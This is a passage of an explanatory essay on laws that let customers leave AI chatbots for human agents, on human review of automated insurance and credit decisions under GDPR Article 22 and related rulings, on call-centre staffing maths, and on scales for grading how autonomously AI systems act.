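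The exit itself doesn't require anyone to decide, because the system transfers the customer when she asks. Fulop's question is a better objection to the part of the proposal that would forbid businesses from advertising customer service and then repeatedly giving irrelevant or wrong answers. An inspector enforcing that part would have to judge the answers.

The insurer can still let its chatbot answer first, and perhaps offer once to help while the customer waits, but the chatbot should not ask her three more questions before transferring her. The option to reach a person should appear on the opening screen, beside the notice that she is talking to AI, and again in the €1,500 offer, because she is most likely to want it then. On the telephone, it should be in the first menu.

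The insurer should also look at how it pays its software supplier. A supplier that earns a fee for each conversation its AI finishes has a reason to make the button for reaching a human hard to find. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Under such pricing, the supplier loses revenue on each transfer, so the insurer should decide where the button goes.

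The Californian Act and the New York proposal both give the customer someone to talk to, but neither entitles her to have a person decide her claim. If she wants a claims handler to judge it from the start, the insurer needs to offer that as a separate option. It should label the two differently, for example "Talk to a person" and "Have a person decide my claim".

### Who answers, and what they can do

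In its June letter, the Chamber of Commerce asked whether a business meets the 15-minute requirement once the customer reaches any live agent, or only when she reaches someone able to deal with her problem. The final text defines an agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support, without mentioning skill or authority, so a business could apparently comply by connecting her to someone who can't deal with the problem.

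This is less than the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, promised. His office's press release, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, quotes him as saying that people deserve to reach "a real person who can help". The National Law Review reports that law professor Adam Levitin also questions whether human agents would solve problems under New York's proposal if they must follow a script or have no authority, and that he expects the cost of compliance to raise prices.

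A human agent can have authority to explain a result, to correct the facts behind it, or to change it. The customer whose floorboards warped after she sent her photographs needs an agent who can at least correct the facts. But if the agent adds the floorboards to the file and must let the AI recalculate the payment, she still has no human decision. If the insurer lets front-line agents settle water damage claims up to a limit, such as €5,000, the first person she reaches can resolve a claim of that size. For larger claims, the agent can stay on the line while transferring her to a senior handler, so she doesn't have to find the next queue herself.

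Formal authority may also mean little if the insurer punishes agents for using it. An agent with a target of six calls an hour has no time to look at photographs of a floor. If her manager asks her to explain every departure from the AI's figure, she will soon stop departing from it. The insurer would do better to assess agents on whether customers have to call again about the same problem.

The human agent may also rely on AI. Many customer service programs suggest replies, and a tired agent can read them out all day. The Californian definition does not prevent this, because a natural person is still providing the service. Suggested replies do little harm when a customer asks about office hours. But when a customer has asked for a person because she thinks the AI is wrong, the insurer should switch off the suggestions, and the agent should work from the policy and the customer's file.

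Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The agent's location may affect accents, wages and jobs, but having an agent with authority to settle the claim is more useful to the customer.

### Whether the case history follows

A customer who has spent 20 minutes describing her kitchen to a chatbot will not want to start again when she switches to a person. Existing software can make that unnecessary. According to PYMNTS, a human agent using Salesforce's software can open the same console the AI used, and a virtual agent from Genesys can verify a caller's identity and pass the full history to a person.

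The agent should not always see the full history first. If the customer wants to discuss the €1,500 offer, the agent needs the figure. But if she has asked for a person to decide her claim, a handler who first sees the AI's estimate of "€1,500, high confidence" may simply approve it. The insurer can send the handler her messages, photographs and policy, and withhold the AI's figure until the handler has written down an estimate.

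The customer's own words should go with the file, because an AI summary can lose important details. The summary "customer reports further damage" leaves out that the floor warped a week later, which might be why the first figure was too low.

If the customer has admitted to the chatbot that the pipe had been dripping for a month, she may not expect a human to read that. The insurer should tell her at the start of the chat who may read the conversation. When she asks for a person, the chatbot can remind her that the agent will receive it. The chatbot should not let her delete a fact that affects the claim, but she can at least explain it.

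### The argument over 15 minutes

The Californian bill began with much tighter limits. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the think tank's testimony from March, objected to a draft that gave businesses five minutes to connect a customer to a person and capped total time on hold at ten. By mid-April, legislators had raised these limits to 15 minutes and an hour and added the words "good faith effort". The Assembly's privacy committee said this wording greatly reduced the burden on businesses. By the end of June, the bill also let businesses offer an appointment instead.

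The April draft would also have given customers an estimate of the wait and a choice between text, email and telephone. The final Act includes neither of these smaller protections. New York's proposal includes the wait estimate, according to PYMNTS, and providing one costs a business little.

The business coalition argued that fixed limits would rush agents, causing stress and mistakes and putting customers' data at risk. It added that telephone calls are not always better than online tools, especially when customers must upload documents to prove their identity. InternetWorks, an association of internet companies, predicted that firms would offer fewer AI tools, because even a small chatbot trial could oblige them to provide human support for everybody.

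The bill's sponsor, the trade union Communications Workers of America, District 9, replied that delay does harm too, because people who cannot reach a service may put their health or job at risk. Frank Arce, a vice president of the union, also claimed that human support is more efficient and better for privacy. Both sides had a financial interest in the bill, since the union's members answer telephones for a living and businesses save money by employing fewer people to do that work.

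I find the objection about hurrying weak in this form.

The limits apply to the time a customer waits to reach an agent and the time she spends on hold. The agent can talk to her for as long as necessary. Agents will feel rushed if the business employs too few of them, but that was already true before the Act.

The coalition had a stronger point about urgent cases. Under a five-minute limit for everyone, a business could not help a customer with a flooded kitchen before one with a question about a misprinted address. It might also have to staff for its busiest hour all day. Allowing appointments answers most of this, because the insurer can call the customer with the misprinted address the next morning. The coalition wanted 48 hours and got one business day. The final text also explicitly lists outages and power cuts as excuses, as the coalition had asked.

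The Reason Foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, whether a person or an AI solves them. That standard would detect service where agents answer within two minutes but can't help. But a business that counts its own solved problems may include customers who gave up. A limit on waiting time is easier to check, and the insurer can measure both waiting times and solved problems.

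Checking compliance also requires records. The Reason Foundation objected that the March draft did not make businesses log their response times, so prosecutors would have to rely on customers' complaints. The final Act doesn't require this either. New York's proposal sets no time limit, but it would require businesses to keep logs for three years showing whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next.

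### How many agents it takes

Suppose 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes on average. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten agents busy without a break. Ten agents would still be too few, because requests come at irregular intervals and agents with no spare capacity couldn't reliably clear the queue left by a busy spell.

Call centres commonly estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. It uses these symbols:

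- λ is the number of requests an hour, here 60.
- μ is the number of conversations one agent can finish in an hour, here 6.
- *a* = λ/μ is the workload, here 10 agents' worth.
- *c* is the number of agents, which must be larger than *a*.
- *t* is the wait in hours that the insurer wants to avoid exceeding, here 0.25.

The formula first gives *C*, the chance that a customer has to wait at all:

*Q* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

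*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*C* = *Q* / (*S* + *Q*)

Here *c*! means *c* × (*c* − 1) × … × 1. *S* and *Q* stand for the relative likelihood that at least one agent is free and that all of them are busy, so *C* is the share of the time when a new caller finds nobody free. The chance of waiting longer than *t* is then:

P(wait > *t*) = *C* × e^(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*)

The number e is about 2.718. The term *c*μ − λ is the agents' spare capacity, the number of extra conversations they could finish in an hour. With 11 agents it is 66 − 60 = 6, and *C* is 0.68, so the chance of waiting more than 15 minutes is 0.68 × e^(−1.5), or about 15 per cent. A twelfth agent doubles the spare capacity to 12 and cuts that chance to about 2 per cent.

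| Requests an hour | Agents | Customers who wait at all | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | 68% | 15% |
| 60 | 12 | 45% | 2% |
| 66 | 12 | 69% | 15% |
| 66 | 13 | 47% | 2% |

If requests rise by a tenth, to 66 an hour, 12 agents do no better than 11 did with 60. A chatbot update that confuses a few more customers could cause such a rise. The insurer would not get much warning from the average wait. With 11 agents and 60 requests an hour, the average is only about seven minutes, even though about nine customers an hour wait more than 15.

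The same formula shows how many fewer staff businesses need when the limit is 15 minutes instead of five. To keep the share of customers who wait longer than five minutes at about 2 per cent, the insurer would need 14 agents instead of 12. The Reason Foundation was right that the tighter limit would require more staff, but at this volume the difference is two people.

Specialisation can lengthen waits by more than that. If the insurer splits its 12 agents into two teams of six, one for water damage and one for everything else, and each team receives 30 requests an hour, the share of customers who wait over 15 minutes rises from 2 to 13 per cent. This happens because agents in one team will sometimes be idle while customers queue for the other, which is a good reason to train most agents to settle most claims. Giving agents more to decide also makes conversations longer. If conversations last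 11 minutes instead of ten, about 18 per cent of customers wait over 15 minutes even with all 12 agents in one team, so an insurer that extends its agents' authority should also add staff.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, that nobody hangs up, and that conversation lengths follow a particular probability distribution. A burst water main violates the first assumption, because the whole street calls at once. Customers who hang up shorten the queue for others, so a short wait may mean that many people have given up. The insurer should use the formula for a first estimate and check that estimate against its own logs.

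### What the customer pays for asking

A business could also limit access to its human agents by charging for it. According to the National Law Review, a US credit rule generally forbids lenders from charging borrowers to make a payment, but allows a fee for an expedited payment made with a live representative's help. The Californian Act does not mention fees.

Suppose a handler's decision costs the insurer €20 more than the AI's, and 3,000 of its 100,000 claimants a year ask for a handler. The insurer could recover the extra €60,000 by charging those 3,000 claimants €20 each or by spreading the cost over all claims at 60 cents each. A €20 fee would take 40% of a €50 claim. It would also deter customers, especially poorer ones, from asking for a handler, even when the AI had misjudged their claims. Spreading the cost is better because these decisions matter too much to people for a handler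 to be treated as a luxury. A €20 discount for customers who accept the AI's decision has the same effect as the fee and is objectionable for the same reasons.

Waiting also burdens people who choose a human, and the insurer adds to that burden needlessly if it understaffs the human queue so that people give up and return to the chatbot. One way to tell is to compare the claims line with the sales line. If someone buying a policy reaches a person in one minute and someone reporting water damage in their kitchen waits 15, the claims wait is longer because of how the insurer chose to assign its staff.

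Customers who choose the human route can also get worse service without noticing. The insurer may staff that route with its newest employees, or let their training lapse as fewer claims reach them. It can check for this by comparing errors and payments on similar claims from both routes.

### Other countries and the right to a life offline

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as electricity. It lets customers ask for a person and sets a target of answering 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average. With 60 requests an hour, the insurer in the staffing example would need 15 agents to answer 95 per cent of them within three minutes; 14 would fall just short. Brazil's Decree 11,034 of 2022 instead requires companies in federally regulated sectors to have people answering the telephone for at least eight hours a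 day.

In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, including insurance. It lets customers ask for human intervention when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the customer signs the contract, and afterwards only in justified cases. A dispute over a €4,000 insurance claim looks like a justified case, but the customer might have to argue that it is. The European Commission has considered a wider right to reach a person as part of its planned Digital Fairness Act.

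Two Swiss cantons have gone further in principle. Voters in Geneva added a right to digital integrity to their constitution in 2023, including a right to a life offline, and Neuchâtel followed in 2024. The right to a life offline protects people who have no smartphone or do not want one. A right to leave a chatbot does not help them, because they never reach it. They need a counter, a postal address or a telephone number.

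However, AI may still judge the paper forms of people who are offline. Constitutional rights also bind mainly public authorities, so a Geneva resident could invoke this right more easily against the tax office than against her insurer. An insurer that wants to serve everyone therefore needs to accept paper claims and offer the choice of a human decision both on the paper form and in the app.

### Finding out with test calls

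The insurer's logs can record that the system offered a transfer and that an agent picked up after nine minutes, but not whether the agent helped the customer. The insurer, a regulator or a consumer group can check this by having testers pose as customers and submit invented claims whose correct outcome they already know.

| What may be wrong | What the tester does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
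| The system traps customers in a loop | Asks for a person and declines to say why | The system asks more questions or returns to the menu |
| The case history gets lost | Tells the chatbot about the warped floor, then asks for a person | The agent has to ask about the damage again |
| The agent has no authority | Reports a fact that should raise the payment | The agent can neither change the payment nor transfer the case to someone who can |
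| The agent reads out AI answers | Asks a question that the chatbot has just answered wrongly | The agent gives the same wrong answer |

For the last test, the insurer can collect questions that its chatbot has got wrong before, such as whether a policy covers the cost of drying out a wall. If the agents get most of them right, they are thinking for themselves. If they repeat the chatbot's errors, a customer who asks for a person still gets the chatbot's answer.

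Testers should use every channel and call at busy times, such as Monday mornings and the day after a storm, as well as at quiet ones. Some testers should speak little of the local language or use a screen reader, because they may not be able to find an exit that is obvious to its designer. The agents should know that test calls happen but not which calls are tests. It also helps to have outsiders make some of the calls, since the manager who designed the exit is poorly placed to judge whether it works.

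A few successful calls are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If testers make *n* randomly timed calls and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten perfect calls are compatible with a failure rate of more than a quarter, while 60 lower the limit to about 5 per cent. At ten minutes each, 60 calls take ten hours of the agents' time, which even a small insurer can spare once a quarter. One failed call can be more useful than the statistics if the tester records exactly where it went wrong, because the insurer can then fix that step and call again.

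## Human review of automated decisions

A customer may first learn about the insurer's AI claims system when it rejects her claim. Perhaps she missed the offer of a human decision, or the insurer had suspended the offer after a flood. She can no longer refuse the AI, but she can ask for human review, in which a person with authority to change the decision reconsiders her claim. How well this protects her depends on what the insurer must tell her and on what the reviewer does.

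### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Rejecting a €4,000 claim would very probably qualify too, but a chatbot's choice of which help page to show would not.

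The word "solely" is harder to apply. A decision is solely automated if the system rejects the claim and sends the letter itself, but not if a handler reads the file, including the system's estimate, and reaches her own conclusion. Many decisions fall between these two cases.

A company may still make solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that guidance on the GDPR points to an internal review by the company but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

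A law that authorises the automation must also supply the safeguards. Germany's data protection act, for example, lets an insurer automate a decision that gives the customer what she asked for. The insurer could use this provision to automate an approval of the €4,000 but not a rejection.

The contract exception matters most to the insurer. European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. An insurer whose handlers can judge claims would struggle to show that it needs AI to judge them without human involvement. Unless it had another legal basis, it would need the customer's explicit consent, and she could effectively opt out by refusing. If the contract exception does apply, she can only ask for human review after the decision.

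### How courts have drawn the line

The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

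Without this ruling, neither company might have owed the woman anything under Article 22. The bank could have said that an employee made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said that it had only calculated a score. The same reasoning would apply if the insurer bought fraud scores from another company and rejected nearly every claim with a high score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

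It did not settle how strong the reliance has to be. An employee who almost always agrees with a score may be following it blindly, or may be reviewing each case carefully and agreeing because the score is usually right. A better test is whether a different score would have changed the decision if everything else in the file had stayed the same.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and Dutch courts had to decide whether people had contributed enough to those decisions. Uber said that members of a specialist team in Kraków had made them and that at least two members had to agree. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications the employees had, and they had not spoken to the drivers. By the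 same reasoning, an insurer gains little by having a second employee sign off on an automated decision if neither employee investigates the claim.

In related cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, the appeal court considered more than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. A single ride assignment may matter little, but together the assignments determine much of a driver's income.

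### What the company must explain

People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

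An organization can disclose a lot about an automated system without explaining its decision to the person affected. Biber reports that a Swedish court ordered the municipality of Trelleborg to release the source code of its automated welfare system. A programmer could check the code for faults that affect every applicant, but an applicant who received nothing could not learn the reason from it.

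An explanation also needs to suit its purpose. Lyons and colleagues describe software that lists changes a person could make to get a different result, such as paying off a debt. This helps someone who accepts the decision and wants to qualify next time, but someone who thinks the decision is wrong needs to know which facts the system used, because it may have counted a debt that belongs to another person with the same name.

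In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, Douglas (2025) doubts that companies can explain their most complex models. Companies can trace each step a decision tree takes from a person's income and debts to the result. With a large language model, they have to use methods that only approximate its reasoning and become less reliable as the model gets more complex. Douglas would therefore restrict fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret.

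That would rule out most systems that read photographs and messages, including the insurer's. A less drastic remedy is to hold the insurer to the reason it gives. If it rejects a claim because of a policy clause and a particular fact, and the customer disproves the fact, the rejection should be overturned, regardless of what happened inside the model. If the insurer gives a new reason during the review, the customer should have a chance to answer that too.

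### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

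The change could let an insurer make automated decisions about a customer without the consent it now needs. The insurer could call automation necessary even if it kept all its claims handlers. The customer would still have the right to contest a decision and to human intervention afterwards.

The governments of the member states have changed their position on the text at least once. A first compromise draft dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, a decision EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The May draft from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble stated that a company may automate a decision that a human could make, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The governments agreed their negotiating position on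 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February, and negotiations between the two will follow. Until a new law takes effect, the present Article 22 applies.

Other parts of the package could make decisions harder to contest even if Article 22 stays as it is. Uber and Ola drivers used their right of access to their data to learn how the platforms' systems affected their work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to those cases and two others. The researchers concluded that employers could more easily resist requests for data, for instance by arguing that a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute represents workers'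 interests, and the final wording may differ, but the worry is reasonable because a driver who requests data to challenge a dismissal is almost always gathering evidence for a dispute.

### Rules in the UK, California and the AI Act

Whether people can refuse an automated decision beforehand, or only have it reviewed afterwards, varies between the main laws:

| Rule | Can the person refuse beforehand? | Can the person get human review afterwards? |
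|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as it stands | Yes, if the company relies on her consent; generally not under the contract or legal exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise it depends on the authorising law |
| UK reform of 2025 | Generally not, except where a decision using sensitive data depends on her consent | Yes |
| California's rules | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only where the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
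| AI Act Article 86 | No | No, only an explanation |

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A company can now automate most significant decisions even if the person hasn't consented and the decision isn't necessary for a contract. It must tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more tightly restricted. A British insurer could therefore let AI reject a customer's claim for a damaged kitchen and offer review afterwards. It would face stricter conditions if she had also claimed for an injury and the AI used her medical records.

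California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care. They don't list insurance, so they would probably not help the customer with the burst pipe. A business must notify people before it uses the technology. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The opt-out requirement has further exceptions for some decisions about admissions, hiring and the allocation of work. A lender, for example, can choose whether to offer its customers an opt-out or an appeal, and it will probably choose whichever is cheaper.

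Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is wider than Article 22 in that it also applies when a person made the decision based on the system's output, but it is narrow in other respects. The Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not claims for water damage to a home. Van Kolfschooten (2024) points out in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that Article 86 also excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as reported in Clubic's interview with EDRi. People may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

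### When a person approves the machine's answer

In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported from internal documents that doctors at the American health insurer refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared the patients' diagnoses with lists of approved treatments, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. If the figure is right, telling a patient that a doctor had refused the claim would have been accurate but would have explained almost nothing about how Cigna reached the decision.

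A company can also employ careful reviewers who never see most of its cases. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic systems that classify images as positive or negative and show a health professional only the borderline ones. The hospital could truthfully say that people and AI work together, but a patient whose scan the system confidently classifies as negative has had a solely automated diagnosis. Whether a diagnosis had human review therefore has to be judged for each patient.

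Legislators have tried to define what a human reviewer must contribute. The test in UK law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". California more specifically requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma et al., 2025) similarly defines human intervention by the person's competence and authority. It is easy to check whether a reviewer has formal authority, but hard for an outsider to tell whether they analysed a file.

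An insurer's records can sometimes show that a human reviewer did not read the files behind the decisions she approved. Suppose, for illustration, that a claims handler needs ten minutes to read a claim, the policy and the photographs. She can read 48 claims in an eight-hour day without breaks. If she approved 400 of the system's recommendations that day, she had 72 seconds for each on average and cannot have read most of the files. Reviewers with enough time may still not judge independently, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

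A company could gain trust by telling people that an employee is involved in its automated decisions, even if she only clicks "approve". Yurrita and colleagues showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals, using either AI alone or AI together with a person. Participants thought the combination was more able and more benevolent, and those who thought the decision-maker was more able also tended to find the process fairer. They were judging a description, so they couldn't know how well the person worked.

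Relying partly on a machine can also make a decision hard to justify. In a 2020 case about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the Hague District Court cited advice that Biber quotes. According to that advice, an authority cannot properly justify actions based even partly on a self-learning system, because its officials do not understand why the system made a connection. This argument is persuasive when an official has only the system's score, but it goes too far when she can verify the result independently, for example by finding the undeclared income in a bank statement.

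The EU's Platform Work Directive avoids much of this difficulty. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains that the directive provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems. A driver therefore does not have to prove that the employee who closed his account merely approved the system's decision. The insurer should likewise review any rejection in which AI played a substantial part, whoever signed it. This would add some reviews, but an insurer that already handles complaints about human decisions would not need an entirely new procedure.

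### A rejected claim

Suppose the insurer's system had rejected the customer's whole €4,000 claim instead of offering her €1,500 (the figures and dates below are also illustrative). The policy excludes damage from leaks lasting more than two weeks, and the system treated a dark stain under the sink as evidence of a slow leak.

On Monday, an insurer tells a customer in its app and by email that an AI system has rejected her claim and no employee has looked at it. The message includes a button, a telephone number and a postal address for requesting a review. She has 60 days to request one, because someone with a flooded kitchen may not read her insurer's messages for a while.

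The insurer gives specific reasons in the same message, because "Your claim does not meet our criteria" would leave her guessing. It names the exclusion, shows her the photograph with the stain and explains that a plumber's report of a sudden burst could change the result. She recognises the stain as coming from a different leak, which a plumber repaired last year.

The claimant sends the invoice for last year's repair and a report from the plumber who replaced the burst pipe. She explains the stain in two sentences of her own, since the insurer doesn't limit her to a form that only has room for facts the system already uses. If she had no invoice, the reviewer could phone the plumber who did last year's repair.

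The reviewer is a claims handler who can approve payments of up to €5,000 without asking a manager. She first reads the policy, the photographs and the new evidence, and writes down what she would pay. She then opens the system's reasons so that she can answer them. She phones the customer because the damage to one cabinet door looks older than the rest, and learns that the first leak had warped the door.

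The GDPR generally gives a company one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and two more if the request is complex. That is a long wait for someone living with a wet floor, so the insurer allows itself ten working days. It pays for a drying machine in the meantime and passes the case to a senior handler if nobody has decided it by the eighth day.

The following Monday, the handler approves €3,700 and leaves out €300 for the cabinet door. She explains both figures in a letter and tells the customer how to take the remaining dispute to an ombudsman or a court. She also records that the system had misclassified an old stain as a continuing leak. A colleague then searches for other claims rejected for the same reason and finds 40, most from customers who never asked for a review. The insurer reopens all 40, because it should correct its mistake whether or not a customer complains.

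### How often people contest, and what changes

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision seem not to contest it, at least in American health insurance. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, examined Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those appealed. KFF also found that customers on the federal insurance marketplace appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims that year, and that insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals appealed.

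These figures include decisions by people as well as machines, so they can't show how often AI was wrong. They do show that a high success rate on appeal helps little if few people appeal. Multiplying the two Medicare percentages gives the share of refusals that were overturned, about 9.6 per cent, so more than 90 per cent stood. Some of those were surely correct, and people probably appeal most often when they have a good case. But Huq's worry that education or wealth predicts who appeals applies here too, and the insurers' figures don't include how many patients with a good case gave up.

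People contest decisions more often in some other settings. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey about content moderation in which 230 of 519 social media users (44 per cent) had appealed. The share is probably lower among users in general, because a survey on that subject may attract people with a grievance. Many of those who appealed had trouble doing so. Some platforms gave no instructions and some never replied, so a low appeal rate on such a platform is not evidence that its users are satisfied.

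The share of reviews that change the result is just as hard to interpret. Let *e* be the share of contested decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers reverse by mistake. The reversal rate is then:

*r* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that two insurers each reverse 5 per cent of contested decisions and their reviewers never reverse a correct one (*f* is zero). At the first, 5 per cent of the contested decisions were wrong and the reviewers corrected them all. At the second, half were wrong and the reviewers corrected one in ten of those. The reversal rate is the same, even though the first insurer makes good decisions and reviews them carefully, while the second makes bad decisions and its reviewers miss most of the errors.

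An insurer can tell which of these two insurers it resembles by having experienced handlers decide a random sample of the upheld cases from scratch, with the full file but without knowing what the system or the first reviewer decided. At the second insurer, reviewers uphold 95 of every 100 contested decisions, and 45 of those 95 are wrong, so handlers who judged correctly would disagree with almost half the sample. At the first insurer, they would disagree with none of it. Real handlers also make mistakes, so two of them should look at each case where the new decision differs from the old one.

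High reversal rates are ambiguous as well. The 81.7 per cent rate in Medicare Advantage may mean that insurers refused treatment they should have approved, or that doctors supplied documents on appeal that were missing from the original request. In the second case, insurers could avoid many appeals by asking for the missing documents before refusing. They should also have handlers decide a sample of uncontested rejections. Otherwise they learn about their mistakes only from customers who had the time and confidence to object.

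## Measuring how much a system does on its own

Article 22 of the GDPR separates decisions that a machine makes alone from all others. This distinction is too coarse for a deployer who wants tighter constraints on systems that do more without people. The insurer's chatbot, its claims system and the customer's assistant each leave a different part of the task to a person. To compare them, the insurer has to grade their degree of automation, which is how much of a task each carries out without human involvement.

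### The main scales

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the wording that later researchers mostly use, it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
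5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it is programmed to judge that worthwhile.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures how a person and a computer share a decision. Suppose the customer's assistant receives the €1,500 offer at night. At level 5 it accepts only if she says yes, while at level 6 it accepts unless she says no within, say, an hour. If she sleeps through the hour, her claim stays open at level 5 but is settled at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards. The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so it makes no sense to average them.

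*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A car's navigation system, for instance, is highly automated in the first two functions, since it collects traffic reports and calculates routes without help. It is much less automated in the third, where it only suggests a route, and not at all in the fourth, because the driver steers.

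SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from level 0 to level 5. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists it beside similar scales for medical robots and AI. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4 the car also handles its own failures in those conditions, for example by pulling over, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere.

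The SAE levels measure who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the car can operate. They do not rank cars by skill, so a level 4 shuttle that never leaves an airport may handle far fewer roads than a level 2 car.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user. An agent here is a system that can take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, as well as produce text. The table applies the paper's five roles to one action, the customer's assistant booking a plumber.

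| Customer's role | What the assistant does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Lists plumbers or drafts a message when she asks | Plans the search, chooses a plumber and makes the booking |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and contacts some plumbers | Edits the plan, rings a plumber her neighbour recommended, and can take over any step |
| Consultant | Plans and runs the search, and asks whether speed or price matters more | Answers and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
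| Approver | Chooses a plumber and a time, then asks for confirmation before paying the deposit | Confirms or rejects the booking |
| Observer | Chooses, books and pays, and finds another plumber if the first cancels | Reads the log or switches the assistant off |

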